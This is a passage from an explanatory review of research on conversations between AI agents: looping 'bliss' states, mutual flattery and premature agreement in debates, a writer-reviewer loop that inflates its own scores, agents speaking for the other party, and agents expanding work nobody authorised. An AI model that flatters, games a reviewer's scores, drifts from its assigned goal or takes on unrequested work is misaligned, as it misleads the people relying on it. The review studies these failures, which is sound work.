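The score can't fall below 1, and two models with identical clouds would score 2. Gemini Flash's 4.08 may well reflect real separation, but Nemotron's 1.50 could arise without any separation. The repeated runs and the neutral roles are better evidence that the regions are real.

A comparison of styles, judged by a third model, also supports them. In self-play, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, scoring 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Grok 4.1 agreed least and rebutted most. Nemotron used forceful language and scored 0.84 on agreement, although its two copies were supposed to be opponents.

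The final messages of the two models were on average 23.6 percent closer together in mixed-play than in self-play. The effect ranged from 68 percent for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved along the line from its own self-play ending to its partner's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. But GPT-4.1 nano appears in only one of the 17 listed pairs, with another OpenAI model, so its score is weak evidence that it is the easiest to lead.

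The measure is also biased toward showing that models move toward their partners. A model's self-play ending serves as both its starting point and one end of the line, so if that ending was unusual, a more ordinary message would appear to have moved partway toward the partner. The evidence that styles transfer between models doesn't have this bias. Models commented more on the conversation when debating Claude Haiku, and flattered more when debating Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5.

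### Repetition without a shared theme

The two base models in the study by Maiti and colleagues, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, settled differently. The 50 opening sentences came equally from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and GPT-4o, and repetition set in with openings from every source. One conversation began with a sentence about train stations at night. The models wrote about stations as places for lovers and travellers, then about coffee shops, and ended in a list that began "I like to go to the local grocery store" and continued through the pharmacy, the post office and the library.

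Other conversations in the set got stuck on other phrases, so the models converged on repetition but not on a common theme. A conversation can get stuck on many different phrases, and its opening helps determine which one.

The limit of 50 tokens per reply probably made the conversations more likely to get stuck on a theme. It often cut a reply off in mid-sentence, and the other model carried on from the fragment. The two were closer to writing one text together than to holding a conversation. Each model also received only the latest fragment, so once that was a list of shops, nothing else in its input suggested a change of subject. Maiti and colleagues acknowledge that longer replies might change the pattern. Agents that receive their whole history might also behave differently.

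The studies differ in how much of the definition of an attractor they tested:

| Study | Different openings | Common end region | Return after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Several open invitations, and audits with tasks | Yes in most open chats, and in about 13% of audits | No test |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card | Variants of one open invitation | A favoured ending for each model, not a universal one | No test |
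| Lopez-Sola and colleagues | One kind of open invitation, five runs per model | Yes for four of seven models | No test |
| Ko and Geiping | 20 topics, two kinds of role | A broad region for each model | No brief disturbance, only a different partner throughout |
| Maiti and colleagues | 50 sentences from five sources | Repetition in 35 of 50 runs, with no common theme | No test |

None of these studies interrupted a settled conversation to see whether it would return to its theme. An easy test would be to insert a news headline at turn 25 and count the turns until the old theme returns. Until someone runs it, "attractor" is partly a metaphor, and nobody can say how long the benefit of an interruption lasts.

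### A small bias that compounds

Ko and Geiping pass on an explanation from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which each model sends back a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies and the effect builds up over many turns. This is the warmth equation with a high k. It predicts that a new prompt will change the ending only if it changes the habit b or the carry-over k, and that a new partner can change it a lot. For models A and B, the level at which A settles is

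x(A) = (b(A) + k(A)·b(B)) / (1 − k(A)·k(B))

Suppose A is the warm model from before, with b = 1 and k = 0.9, and B is a reserved one, with b = 0 and k = 0.5. A's warmth settles at 10 when it talks to a copy of itself and at 1.8 when it talks to B, a drop of more than four fifths. With a partner that adds no warmth of its own (b = 0) but responds to the other model's warmth as strongly as A does (k = 0.9), A settles at 5.3.

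As predicted, most models in the debates ended somewhere between their own self-play region and their partner's, and some shifted less than others. The size of the effect fits the prediction less well. If both models have the same k, mixed play should narrow the gap between them by 2k/(1 + k) under the equation, which is 95 percent for k = 0.9. The measured average of 23.6 percent corresponds to a k of about 0.13, and at that value a habit grows by only 15 percent. Chance differences between individual messages and the instruction to disagree would both make k look smaller than it is. Still, the debates give little support to strong compounding. When copies of one model discussed a topic in neutral roles, their opinions levelled off and did not become steadily more extreme.

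A model may settle into repetition even without a partner. Anthropic also studied what Mythos Preview does when a user repeatedly sends only the word "hi". After about seven puzzled turns, the model began a story, a newsletter or a series of fun facts and made it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or another "hi". The user never responded to what the model wrote, so any compounding must have come from the model rereading its own earlier messages. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing (2025)* describes a related result. Single models instructed to keep attending to their own processing produced first-person reports of experience that resembled each other across model families more than descriptions from the control conditions did.

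Mixed-play might therefore do less than the equation suggests, since each agent still carries its own history into every turn.

### Copying recent text

Repetition in the conversation history can also lead to more repetition, as with the flour agents' polite replies. If this copying were the whole explanation, base models would get stuck as readily as assistants, and two different models as readily as two copies of the same model. A new prompt would also change a loop's content but not its likelihood. The conversations between Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 are consistent with the first two predictions, but Maiti and colleagues did not run either model with a copy of itself for comparison.

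Copying recent text explains why a conversation stays in a state much better than it explains how the conversation got there. It can't explain where Opus 4's conversations went, because an agent that only continued recent text would have kept planning its criminal network, whereas Opus 4 moved on to the Buddha.

### Trained assistant manners

Developers train assistants to be warm, agreeable and interested in the other party, so when two assistants talk, both behave this way. If this training explains how their conversations end up, the end state should vary with a model's training, and base models should repeat themselves without expressing gratitude. Changing the prompt should matter mainly when it replaces the assistant's manner with another one. When two different models talk, one should pick up some of the other's manner.

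Much of this holds. The base models listed shops and did not thank each other. Claude's end states differed between generations even though Anthropic gave each one the same kind of invitation, and flattery spread from some models to their debating partners. Audit roles usually kept Opus 4 out of the bliss state. But Ko and Geiping found similar regions whether their agents argued as opponents or talked as neutral discussants, so assigning a role doesn't always override a model's underlying manner.

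The cleanest test would be to let one model talk to itself before and after its assistant training, under the same prompts, but nobody has run it. The comparison of base models with Claude can't separate the effects of training from those of size, age and reply length. The training text of models trained after May 2025 may also include descriptions of Claude's spiritual bliss, so some of these models could be reproducing a famous story about what two AI models do when left alone.

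### Themes that resist further development

A conversation may also settle on themes that no participant can add to or dispute. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* describes four ways this could happen: each turn might make the conversation simpler, more about itself, more confident or harder to contradict. "Everything is one" is simple, confident and hard to contradict, though it isn't about the conversation itself. If this explanation is right, different models should reach such themes as easily as copies of the same model do, and a prompt that supplies facts to check or positions to defend should prevent it.

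The later Claude results count against the explanation based on confidence, because Mythos Preview most often settles on uncertainty. They fit the explanation based on self-reference, since each message about why the conversation can't end gives the agents more to discuss. The debates are a problem for all of these explanations, because the models drifted into characteristic styles even though the topics were contestable and the agents had arguments to use. Grok 4.1 even kept a strong position throughout. An empty theme may make it easier for a conversation to settle, but conversations can settle without one.

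The post also considers whether models simply prefer bliss. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts, it described them as joyous and worth continuing. But its highest-rated tasks in a separate preference test included designing a cheap water filter, and the copies showed no tendency to do that when left free. Copies that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, usually before any bliss began.

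The evidence best fits an explanation in which training determines the themes a conversation drifts toward and the growing history keeps it on them. That would explain why a new generation of Claude had new themes but still looped. It also suggests that two business agents whose history is full of references to flour are more likely to get stuck exchanging compliments about flour than discussing cosmic unity.

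## Mutual flattery and premature agreement

The flour agents' compliments waste tokens but change nothing, because the order is already settled. Agreement can do more harm before a decision is made. Suppose the bakery also runs a bookkeeping agent that checks large purchases. The ordering agent proposes buying 200 sacks while flour is cheap. The bookkeeping agent calls this a smart way to save money and approves it, although the bakery has room for only 60.

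### Why approval invites approval

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so models learn to agree even when they shouldn't, a tendency called sycophancy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) points out that a model can also defer to a counterpart in a negotiation, which may lead it to concede too early. One likely reason is that programs often put another agent's message in the slot meant for the user's.

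A person who gets bad advice from a flattering assistant may still notice the problem, because they have to live with the result. When two assistants talk, each treats the other as the user, and neither bears the consequences. Suppose an ordering agent proposes buying more flour than there is room to store, and a bookkeeping agent approves. The ordering agent takes the approval as confirmation and suggests 300 sacks, which the bookkeeping agent also praises. A third agent that joins now would read a history with several endorsements and no objections.

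### Separating courtesy from changed answers

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned job. Under this definition, thanks and compliments count only if they get in the way of the work. A practical test is to compare an agent's decision before and after the conversation. Agreement has changed the answer if, for example, the bookkeeping agent would have rejected 200 sacks on its own but approves them without learning anything new.

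This comparison is easiest when the right answer is known, so most experiments use debates over test questions. Several agents answer alone, read each other's answers and then answer again. Yao and colleagues ran five-round debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They took the questions on which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right, and counted how often the debate ended with at least one agent wrong. On a test of common sense, this happened in 82 percent of cases with two copies of Qwen and 43 percent with three. This measure is harsh because it also counts debates that end in disagreement as failures.

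The study also counted how often agents abandoned correct answers, and used GPT-5 mini to score how much each agent echoed the others. The two measures had a correlation of 0.90, but GPT-5 mini was told to look for agents that changed their answers to match others. Both measures therefore partly count the same events, which makes the correlation weaker evidence than it looks.

Changing the agents' sycophancy directly is a better test. Yao and colleagues wrote eight sets of instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first. Two copies of Qwen scored between 82.0 and 83.9 percent on the common sense test, with the lowest score when both were peacemakers. Qwen paired with Llama scored between 79.0 and 82.1 percent, with the highest score when both were troublemakers. In many other settings, the best pair combined a more agreeable agent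 with a less agreeable one. Sycophancy therefore seems to lower scores, but only slightly, and neither pairing matched the 85.5 percent that Qwen scored alone.

### How often agents give up correct answers

Models differ widely in how often they abandon correct answers after reading their peers' answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) put ten copies of the same small model through three rounds on difficult mathematics and science questions. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B agents abandoned 7 percent of their correct answers, while Ministral 3 8B agents abandoned 70 percent.

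The 70 percent figure is probably not a sign of flattery. Ministral agents adopted the most common answer only about a quarter of the time, and they agreed with each other less than agents working alone did. A long prompt full of other agents' calculations seems to have confused them. Counting abandoned correct answers therefore can't measure sycophancy without also recording what the agents switched to.

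Scripted peers remove this confusion. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small models the answers of six invented peers, without reasons. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9 percent of their correct answers, compared with 15.6 percent when the peers were divided. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5 percent of their mistakes, up from 32.7 percent.

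Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct, but their comparison exaggerates the difference. In the divided group, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one, so the group already favored the right answer. Switching to six wrong peers was therefore a bigger change than switching to six right ones. The gap between 62.9 and 51.5 percent is a fairer measure, though some of it probably arises because the questions the models first got wrong were harder.

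Following six peers who all agree can be sensible, since six independent judges who reach the same answer are often right. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and talking makes them even less independent. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured this for groups of three copies with

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents in whether they are right. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the group counts as three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and the group counts as one. After twelve rounds of debate, groups counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, while agents that spent twelve rounds reconsidering alone counted as 1.70 to 2.10. Three approvals of the flour purchase might therefore be worth little more than one.

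### Agreement without persuasion

An agent may state the majority's answer without being persuaded by it. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer Madrid, a model must first identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. Three scripted peers then insisted on a wrong answer, such as Rome. Depending on the model, between 8 and 90 percent of agents gave in.

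Ni and Zou then used a technique that estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is close to producing. In Qwen3.5-4B agents that had given in, the original middle step ranked among the top 100 words more often than an unrelated step did, by 85 percentage points. The difference was 22 to 24 points for two other models and only 3 for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that counting votes can overstate how many agents a debate has persuaded, though it doesn't prove that the agents privately believed their first answer.

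Whether an agent can see its own earlier answer also affects how often it gives in. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8 percent of questions when it could see that answer and on 89 percent when Ni and Zou hid it. A program that deletes old messages to save tokens could therefore accidentally make its agents more likely to give in.

### Whether more rounds help

Results conflict on whether more rounds of debate improve accuracy. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), one round raised accuracy on a set of optimisation problems from 54.1 to 79.3 percent, and later rounds added little. *When Order Matters* (2026) found gains on difficult science questions up to about the fourth round. In *L-MAD* (2026), accuracy on legal questions gradually fell as agents held more rounds.

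A simple model can account for all three patterns. Suppose that a share a of answers is currently right, and that in each round agents abandon a share v of the right answers and correct a share r of the wrong ones. After another round, the share of right answers is

a(1 − v) + (1 − a)r

This is higher than a if a is below r/(r + v) and lower if a is above it, so more debate helps a group that starts below this level and hurts one that starts above it. Bertalanič and Fortuna report both rates for three models on two tests. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, v was 21.4 percent and r was 15.8 percent, which gives a level of 42 percent, compared with the team's score of 45 percent. In five of the six cases, the formula comes within eight points of the team's score, even though it treats all questions as equally hard and ignores the final vote.

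A gain from extra rounds doesn't show that the discussion helped. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, agents that revised their answers alone scored higher than debating agents in all six cases, though the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone.

Sycophancy may explain only part of the damage. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared votes taken before and after debate for ten groups of agents on three tests, and accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons. Telling agents to maximise a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce the number of right answers they abandoned. But an instruction is a weak way to test whether a trained habit is responsible, and this one still asked each agent for an "updated answer", which invites a change.

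Most of these debates used small models or models from 2024. Stronger models change their answers less often, according to *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026), so the rates for today's leading models may be much lower.

### Facts that only one agent holds

Even strong models can agree too early when each agent knows something different. Suppose four agents are choosing between two mills. All four know the same three advantages of the first mill, and each also knows one advantage of the second that the others don't. If every advantage counts equally, the second mill is better, with four advantages to three. But each agent starts out knowing three advantages of the first mill and only one of the second, so all four may vote for the wrong mill even without any flattery.

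Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which groups of four agents made such choices about hiring, investments or property. Each model was tested in 400 episodes, in which the agents discussed the options and then voted. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for the other models. Four agents voting at random would give the right option at least three votes in 31 percent of episodes, so most of these models gained little or nothing from their discussions.

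A single agent that received all the facts was right nearly 100 percent of the time. The agents could therefore reason well enough, and the groups failed because of how they shared or weighed what they knew. People have the same problem. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of studies in which human groups spent much more time on information all members had than on facts only one member knew.

These results show that the agents converged early, but not why. An agent might never mention its fact because it doesn't realise the others lack it. It might mention the fact once and drop it when nobody responds, or the others might read it and give it too little weight. An agent might also hold back an objection to be agreeable. Only this last case is sycophancy, and the final vote doesn't show which one occurred.

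Checking when each fact first appears in the discussion would help a developer see why a group chose badly. If the decisive facts never appear, the developer could have agents list what they know before giving opinions. If the facts do appear, the agents need to weigh them better. Making agents more trusting is not a general solution, because agents in another Anthropic experiment relied too much on a source that lied.

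### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

Agents can also reach agreement without exchanging arguments or praise. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in August 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia simulated groups of up to 1,000 agents choosing between two arbitrary letters, k and z. Each group began evenly split. The program repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it the others' current choices and asked which letter it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and no instruction to agree, and neither letter was correct.

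For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing k closely followed

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where m is the share of agents choosing k minus the share choosing z, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents have chosen k, m is 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent chooses k about 60 percent of the time, which only matches its current share. With β = 3, it chooses k about 77 percent of the time, so the lead tends to grow until everyone agrees.

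Larger groups need a higher β to agree fully, about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000, but for most models β falls as the group grows. This limits how large a group can be and still agree fully. De Marzo and colleagues estimate the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limits to models' difficulty spotting a narrow majority in a long list, although De Marzo and colleagues found no major differences between models on simple counting tasks.

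The experiment shows that agents can converge just by following the majority, without any flattery, but it can't show that they would follow a majority that was clearly wrong. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can cooperate on complex tasks.

Real options also have meaningful names, and models may prefer one from the start. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that larger groups became more likely to settle on a particular word, usually the one that individual agents already preferred. Adding agents to a vote may therefore only make the option the model already favors more likely to win.

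### A writer and a reviewer

Suppose the bakery has one agent write a leaflet for a new rye loaf and another review it. The reviewer gives the first draft 6 out of 10 and asks for more vivid detail. The writer adds a paragraph about golden fields and gets a 7. The reviewer then asks for more warmth, the writer adds a mention of a grandmother, and the score rises to 8. By the fifth round the leaflet scores 9, but it is twice as long and no longer mentions the price.

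The reviewer can see that the writer followed its advice, so it may be rewarding obedience more than quality. If both agents use the same model, they may also share a bias toward golden fields. Both explanations can hold even if the reviewer isn't trying to please the writer.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed this pattern when GPT-3.5 acted as both writer and reviewer, revising 23 college application essays over five rounds. The reviewer's scores rose well above the human graders' scores, which fell in the last round. On grammar, however, both the reviewer and the humans saw continued improvement. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, so it may be smaller still with current models.

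A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the humans'. When the writer and reviewer could see different amounts of the history, the gap between the reviewer's scores and the humans' shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues therefore suspect that shared history leads both agents to misread the grading criteria in the same way.

The bakery could detect the problem by showing 20 people the first and last drafts in random order, without scores, and asking which is better. If the drafts were equally good, 15 or more people would choose the last one only about 2 percent of the time. A fresh reviewing agent would be cheaper but might favor the same kind of writing as the agent that wrote the leaflet. The best measure is bread sales, so the bakery could hand out the two versions in alternate weeks and count the loaves sold.

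### When quick agreement is right

Agents often agree quickly because the answer is easy. In the debates analysed in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, groups that finished after one round were right about 82 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for groups that needed more. Early agreement is therefore a reasonable sign that a group can stop, although the gap doesn't mean that longer discussion caused the errors, because harder questions take more rounds.

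Continuing a debate can also put a good answer at risk. For a group that is already right 82 percent of the time, another round helps only if agents correct wrong answers at more than 4.6 times the rate at which they abandon right ones. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's mathematics test, the ratio for Qwen2.5-7B was 2.7. The system in *SLMJury* (2026) avoids this risk by ending the debate as soon as all three agents agree. When the agents initially disagreed, the correct one abandoned its answer in 35 to 40 percent of cases.

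Instructing agents to always find an objection would be a poor way to prevent flattery, because some requests should be approved immediately. If a bakery's ordering agent asks for the usual 40 sacks at the usual price, the bookkeeping agent should approve in one turn. If the request is for 200 sacks, it should check how much room the bakery has before replying.

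## Drift from the assigned role and task

The bookkeeping agent that approves 200 sacks of flour makes a bad decision, but it is still doing the bakery's bookkeeping. In a longer conversation, an agent may stop doing its job altogether. It may begin to speak for the other side, or keep its role but take on work that nobody requested.

### How drift builds

The bakery writes its agent's system prompt once, and everything the agent reads after that is conversation. Suppose the prompt has 500 tokens and each message has 100. After n messages, the prompt's share of the text is

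500 / (500 + 100n)

After 10 messages, the prompt's share is a third, and the mill's messages make up another third. After 40 messages, the prompt's share has fallen to 11 percent and the mill's has risen to 44 percent.

A model can still give a short instruction a lot of weight, so length alone doesn't determine how much the instruction counts. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this weight in one attention head of Llama 2 7B. An attention head is a part of a model that sets how much each earlier token counts toward the next one. The weight on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote a message, but dropped sharply between turns, after the partner's text had come in. If only length mattered, the weight would also have fallen while the model was writing.

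Li, Liu and colleagues also had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk for eight rounds under different instructions, such as one to reply in French and the other to be joyful. For each round, they swapped the partner's message for a test question and had a program score the answer, for instance on how likely it was to be French. Across 200 conversations, the agents gradually stopped following their own instructions and began to follow their partner's, which they could only have picked up from the partner's messages. The researchers hypothesize that the falling attention causes this drift. The models they tested are old.

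Each departure can also become a precedent. Once the bakery's agent has recommended the mill's premium flour, that recommendation is part of the history that the model continues. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated investment fund. The agents were instructed to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages pressing them to cut emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps, but newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 235B, hardly drifted. When the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted, Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to maximising profit.

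Replacing a drifting agent with a better model may therefore not help if the new model reads the old agent's history. However, some of the effect could come from the inherited portfolio. In a related test, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones.

### Customers who speak for the hotel

The echoing study by Shekkizhar and colleagues provides the fullest measurements of role drift between agents. The researchers gave each agent private aims. In the hotel conversations, the customer agent had a budget of $150 a night and earned a point for every dollar it saved, while the hotel agent earned points for profit and for selling the better beds. Each agent had its own tools and saw only the other's messages. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer with three of the seller, for 66 configurations, and ran more than 2,500 conversations about hotel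 rooms, cars, industrial supplies and medical complaints. GPT-4o then judged from each completed conversation whether either agent had taken on the other's role.

In the three kinds of sale, the echoing rate ranged from 5 to 70 percent depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was consistently high, at 64 to 73 percent, and GPT-5 consistently low, at 2 to 10 percent. GPT-4o echoed in 58 percent of car sales but only 17 percent of supply purchases. Larger models did not reliably echo less, since the small Llama 3.1 8B echoed in only 11.5 percent of conversations. Models that reasoned before answering averaged 32.8 percent, against 37.7 percent for those that didn't, and increasing the reasoning effort made almost no difference.

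In one hotel conversation, a customer agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts a price of $140 and gives the name John Smith. After the hotel's agent confirms the reservation, the customer agent replies as if it were the hotel, saying "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" and "we look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel".

That slip came after the booking and probably did no harm. A customer agent running on o3 made a worse one when it was supposed to buy batteries. The supplier had no details of the right type, so the customer agent wrote a formal proposal to sell 100,000 of them at $3.20 each. In a car sale, the dealer's agent asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer agent replied as if it were the dealer, saying it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer's agent accepted, which saved the customer $1,000.

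The rates measure how often agents slip out of their roles but not how much harm the slips do, because a yes-or-no count treats all three slips alike. The 93 percent completion rate doesn't measure that harm either, because it counts bad deals as completed.

### Why customer agents slip

Customer agents echoed more than seller agents did. Developers mostly train assistants to serve people, which is closer to playing a seller than playing a customer. If agents only copied recent text, both sides should echo about equally. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because all the sellers ran on three models that the researchers describe as low in echoing.

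In some of these slips, the agent may have mistaken the other agent for its own client rather than taken on the other agent's role. In another hotel conversation, the customer agent tells the hotel "I've saved that offer for you" and asks whether it can help with anything else. Customer agents did have a tool for saving offers, so this message would make sense as a report to the agent's client. Programs that put the other agent's messages in the user's slot would encourage this confusion.

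*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) provides evidence that how messages are labelled affects echoing. The study simulated conversations in which a client brings an everyday problem to a responder. With an ordinary shared transcript, human readers found echoing in 9 to 82 percent of conversations, depending on the pair of models. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 echoed in 41 percent and two copies of Qwen-Plus in 19 percent. In one example, a client who wants help with financial planning soon asks the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" When the program relabelled every message as the agent's own or its partner's, the readers found no echoing.

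The effect is large for such a small change, but confusing labels can't explain everything. Each agent in the hotel study kept its own copy of the history, apparently with its own messages marked as such, and many still echoed. Luo and Laban suggest that assistant training also contributes, as does a feedback loop in which one agent's slip enters the other's history and both then treat it as normal.

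### When roles slip, and how far to trust the rates

In the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, echoing first appeared at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that lasted an average of 9.6 turns. If the risk of echoing starting were the same at every turn, the average first appearance would come no later than turn 5.3, the midpoint of those conversations. The risk must therefore rise as the conversation goes on. Conversations without echoing were shorter, at 8.7 turns, but this difference proves little because a longer conversation has more chances for echoing to start.

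Echoing might rise in later turns because the partner's text accumulates, or because most deals close around turn 8 or 9 and confirmations read much the same whichever agent writes them. Having the agents negotiate three rooms instead of one would delay the close and help separate these explanations. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 rarely echoed, but when they did, it was around turn 3 or 4, so gradual accumulation doesn't seem to explain their failures.

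GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human reviewers 91.1 percent of the time. About 13 percent of the conversations it flagged were false alarms, and it missed a slip in about 4 percent of those it passed. If these error rates hold for every model, a flagged share of j means a true share of about

0.87j + 0.04(1 − j)

The average for reasoning models then falls only slightly, from 32.8 to about 31 percent, but the range narrows from 5 to 70 percent to about 8 to 62 percent.

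GPT-4o flagged 28 percent of one sample, while three other judges flagged 38 to 46 percent. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may therefore undercount echoing. Based on the human reviews, however, the other judges probably overcount, since the formula gives about 27 percent for that sample. Luo and Laban's results also suggest caution about model judges, since theirs flagged up to 24 percent of the relabelled conversations, in which people found no echoing.

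Shekkizhar and colleagues analysed only completed conversations, so their rates leave out any negotiation that collapsed because of confused roles. They also capped conversations at about 12 turns per agent, which leaves open whether drift keeps growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it levels off. They measured how far three open models' word probabilities departed from GPT-4.1's while the models played customers with set goals, and fitted

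change in drift = a + b × current drift

If b is negative, drift settles at −a/b, much as warmth did in the earlier model of compliments. But random variation from turn to turn can also produce a negative b, and the conversations were short. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects a median of 73 interactions before drift appears, but that figure comes from a simulation, not a count of real failures.

### Newer models

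All the models in the hotel study date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published the same test on the leading models of late 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from coding sessions between people and agents. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied such sessions at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. A model might answer that it has no preferences in a fresh chat but choose Python after a long session.

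Seventeen of 23 models moved away from the usual assistant manner by at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale, compared with their answers after meaningless filler of the same length. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points, GPT-6 hardly shifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell between them, so newer models are not always steadier.

Choosing Python is very different from working for the hotel, and the models still gave assistant-like answers to direct questions about their identity. The shift was also present by the first measurement and did not build up, so it may not have the same cause as echoing. Its size is uncertain too. Across all 57 sessions, five judges disagreed even about its direction, and their combined estimate was about 1 percent of the scale.

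### A Designer and a Programmer

Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, studied what happens when pairs of agents talk for much longer. A Designer was told to respond with design suggestions, and a Programmer was told to respond only with C code. Their task was to "write a mathematical game of Fibonacci", the series in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The researchers tested 12 pairings of seven open models, running each pairing twice for up to 10,000 iterations.

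The researchers recorded whether each pair reached a correct program and kept it, and also noted repetition, role changes and switches to other languages. They did not give instability a single score. Only one pair, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 70B, started with a correct program and kept it to the end. Three pairs started with one and abandoned it after 3, 21 and 69 iterations. In *What are you talking about*, a blog post about the study, co-author Miroslaw Staron writes that these pairs "talked themselves out of it". The other eight pairs never had a correct program.

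Roles changed less predictably. Two pairs swapped roles after a few iterations, and in four others both agents designed, programmed and tested. Eight of the 12 pairs fell into repetition, in one case for 9,730 iterations.

No pair found a correct program after the start, so a correct start was the only clear sign of possible success. Repetition did not predict failure, since the successful pair repeated itself for 7,655 iterations. Clear roles did not predict success either, since the Qwen3 pair and the Llama 3.2 pair kept their roles and wrote code that always compiled, but they never produced the game.

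Basu and colleagues conclude that performance depends more on separate roles, compatible models and how the agents interact than on model size. Their results provide little support for this, because the only successful pair was the largest and had blurred roles. One success among 12 pairs on a single task is too little evidence to establish what makes a pair stable.

In every pair that started with a correct program, the Programmer wrote it, and the Designer usually led the pair off task by raising a related topic. The Designer's instructions called for suggestions and included no way to declare the work finished, so even a perfect program would have drawn another suggestion, much as CAMEL's "Next request" kept its agents going.

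### Role drift, task drift and a changed plan

Role drift and task drift are separate problems, since the Designer could keep its role perfectly and still ruin the work. In role drift, an agent speaks or acts for the wrong party, as the customer agents did when they spoke for the hotel. In task drift, an agent keeps its role but works on the wrong thing. For example, the bakery's and the mill's agents might finish the flour order and then, while still representing their own businesses, start designing a joint loyalty card that neither business asked for. The relay between Ash and Flux drifted from its task in this way when it grew into a project.

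*Loop Engineering* (2026), which describes a way to coordinate coding agents, uses the term "authority drift" for agents that treat a broad objective as permission to expand their work. An instruction such as "look after our relationship with the mill" leaves room for a loyalty card, while "order 40 sacks" does not. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* lists MAST failure shares of 7.4 percent for leaving the task and 1.5 percent for acting outside a role, which match the count by Cemri and colleagues. The agents in that data mostly worked in teams with a common goal, so they had less reason to keep their roles separate than a buyer and a seller do.

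Changing the plan can also be the right decision. Suppose the bakery's agent is told to buy rye flour, learns that the mill has run out, and buys spelt because the baker allows substitutes. A test that compared the purchase with the original order would wrongly report drift. *Loop Engineering* also warns about the opposite mistake, in which an agent relies on an approval for a plan that has since changed.

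A developer can check whether new information from outside the conversation prompted the change and whether the agent had authority to make it. The spelt order meets both conditions, but the loyalty card meets neither, because the idea came from the agents' own messages and nobody authorised it.

### Measuring drift

To measure role drift, a developer can copy the conversation and put a test question to the copy, which leaves the original undisturbed. Luo and Laban ask agents about their assigned character's values, motives and ways of coping, once before the conversation and again at set points during it. They convert the answers into lists of numbers and calculate

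drift = 1 − similarity

where a similarity of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. The bakery might ask its agent, "Whose costs are you trying to keep down?"

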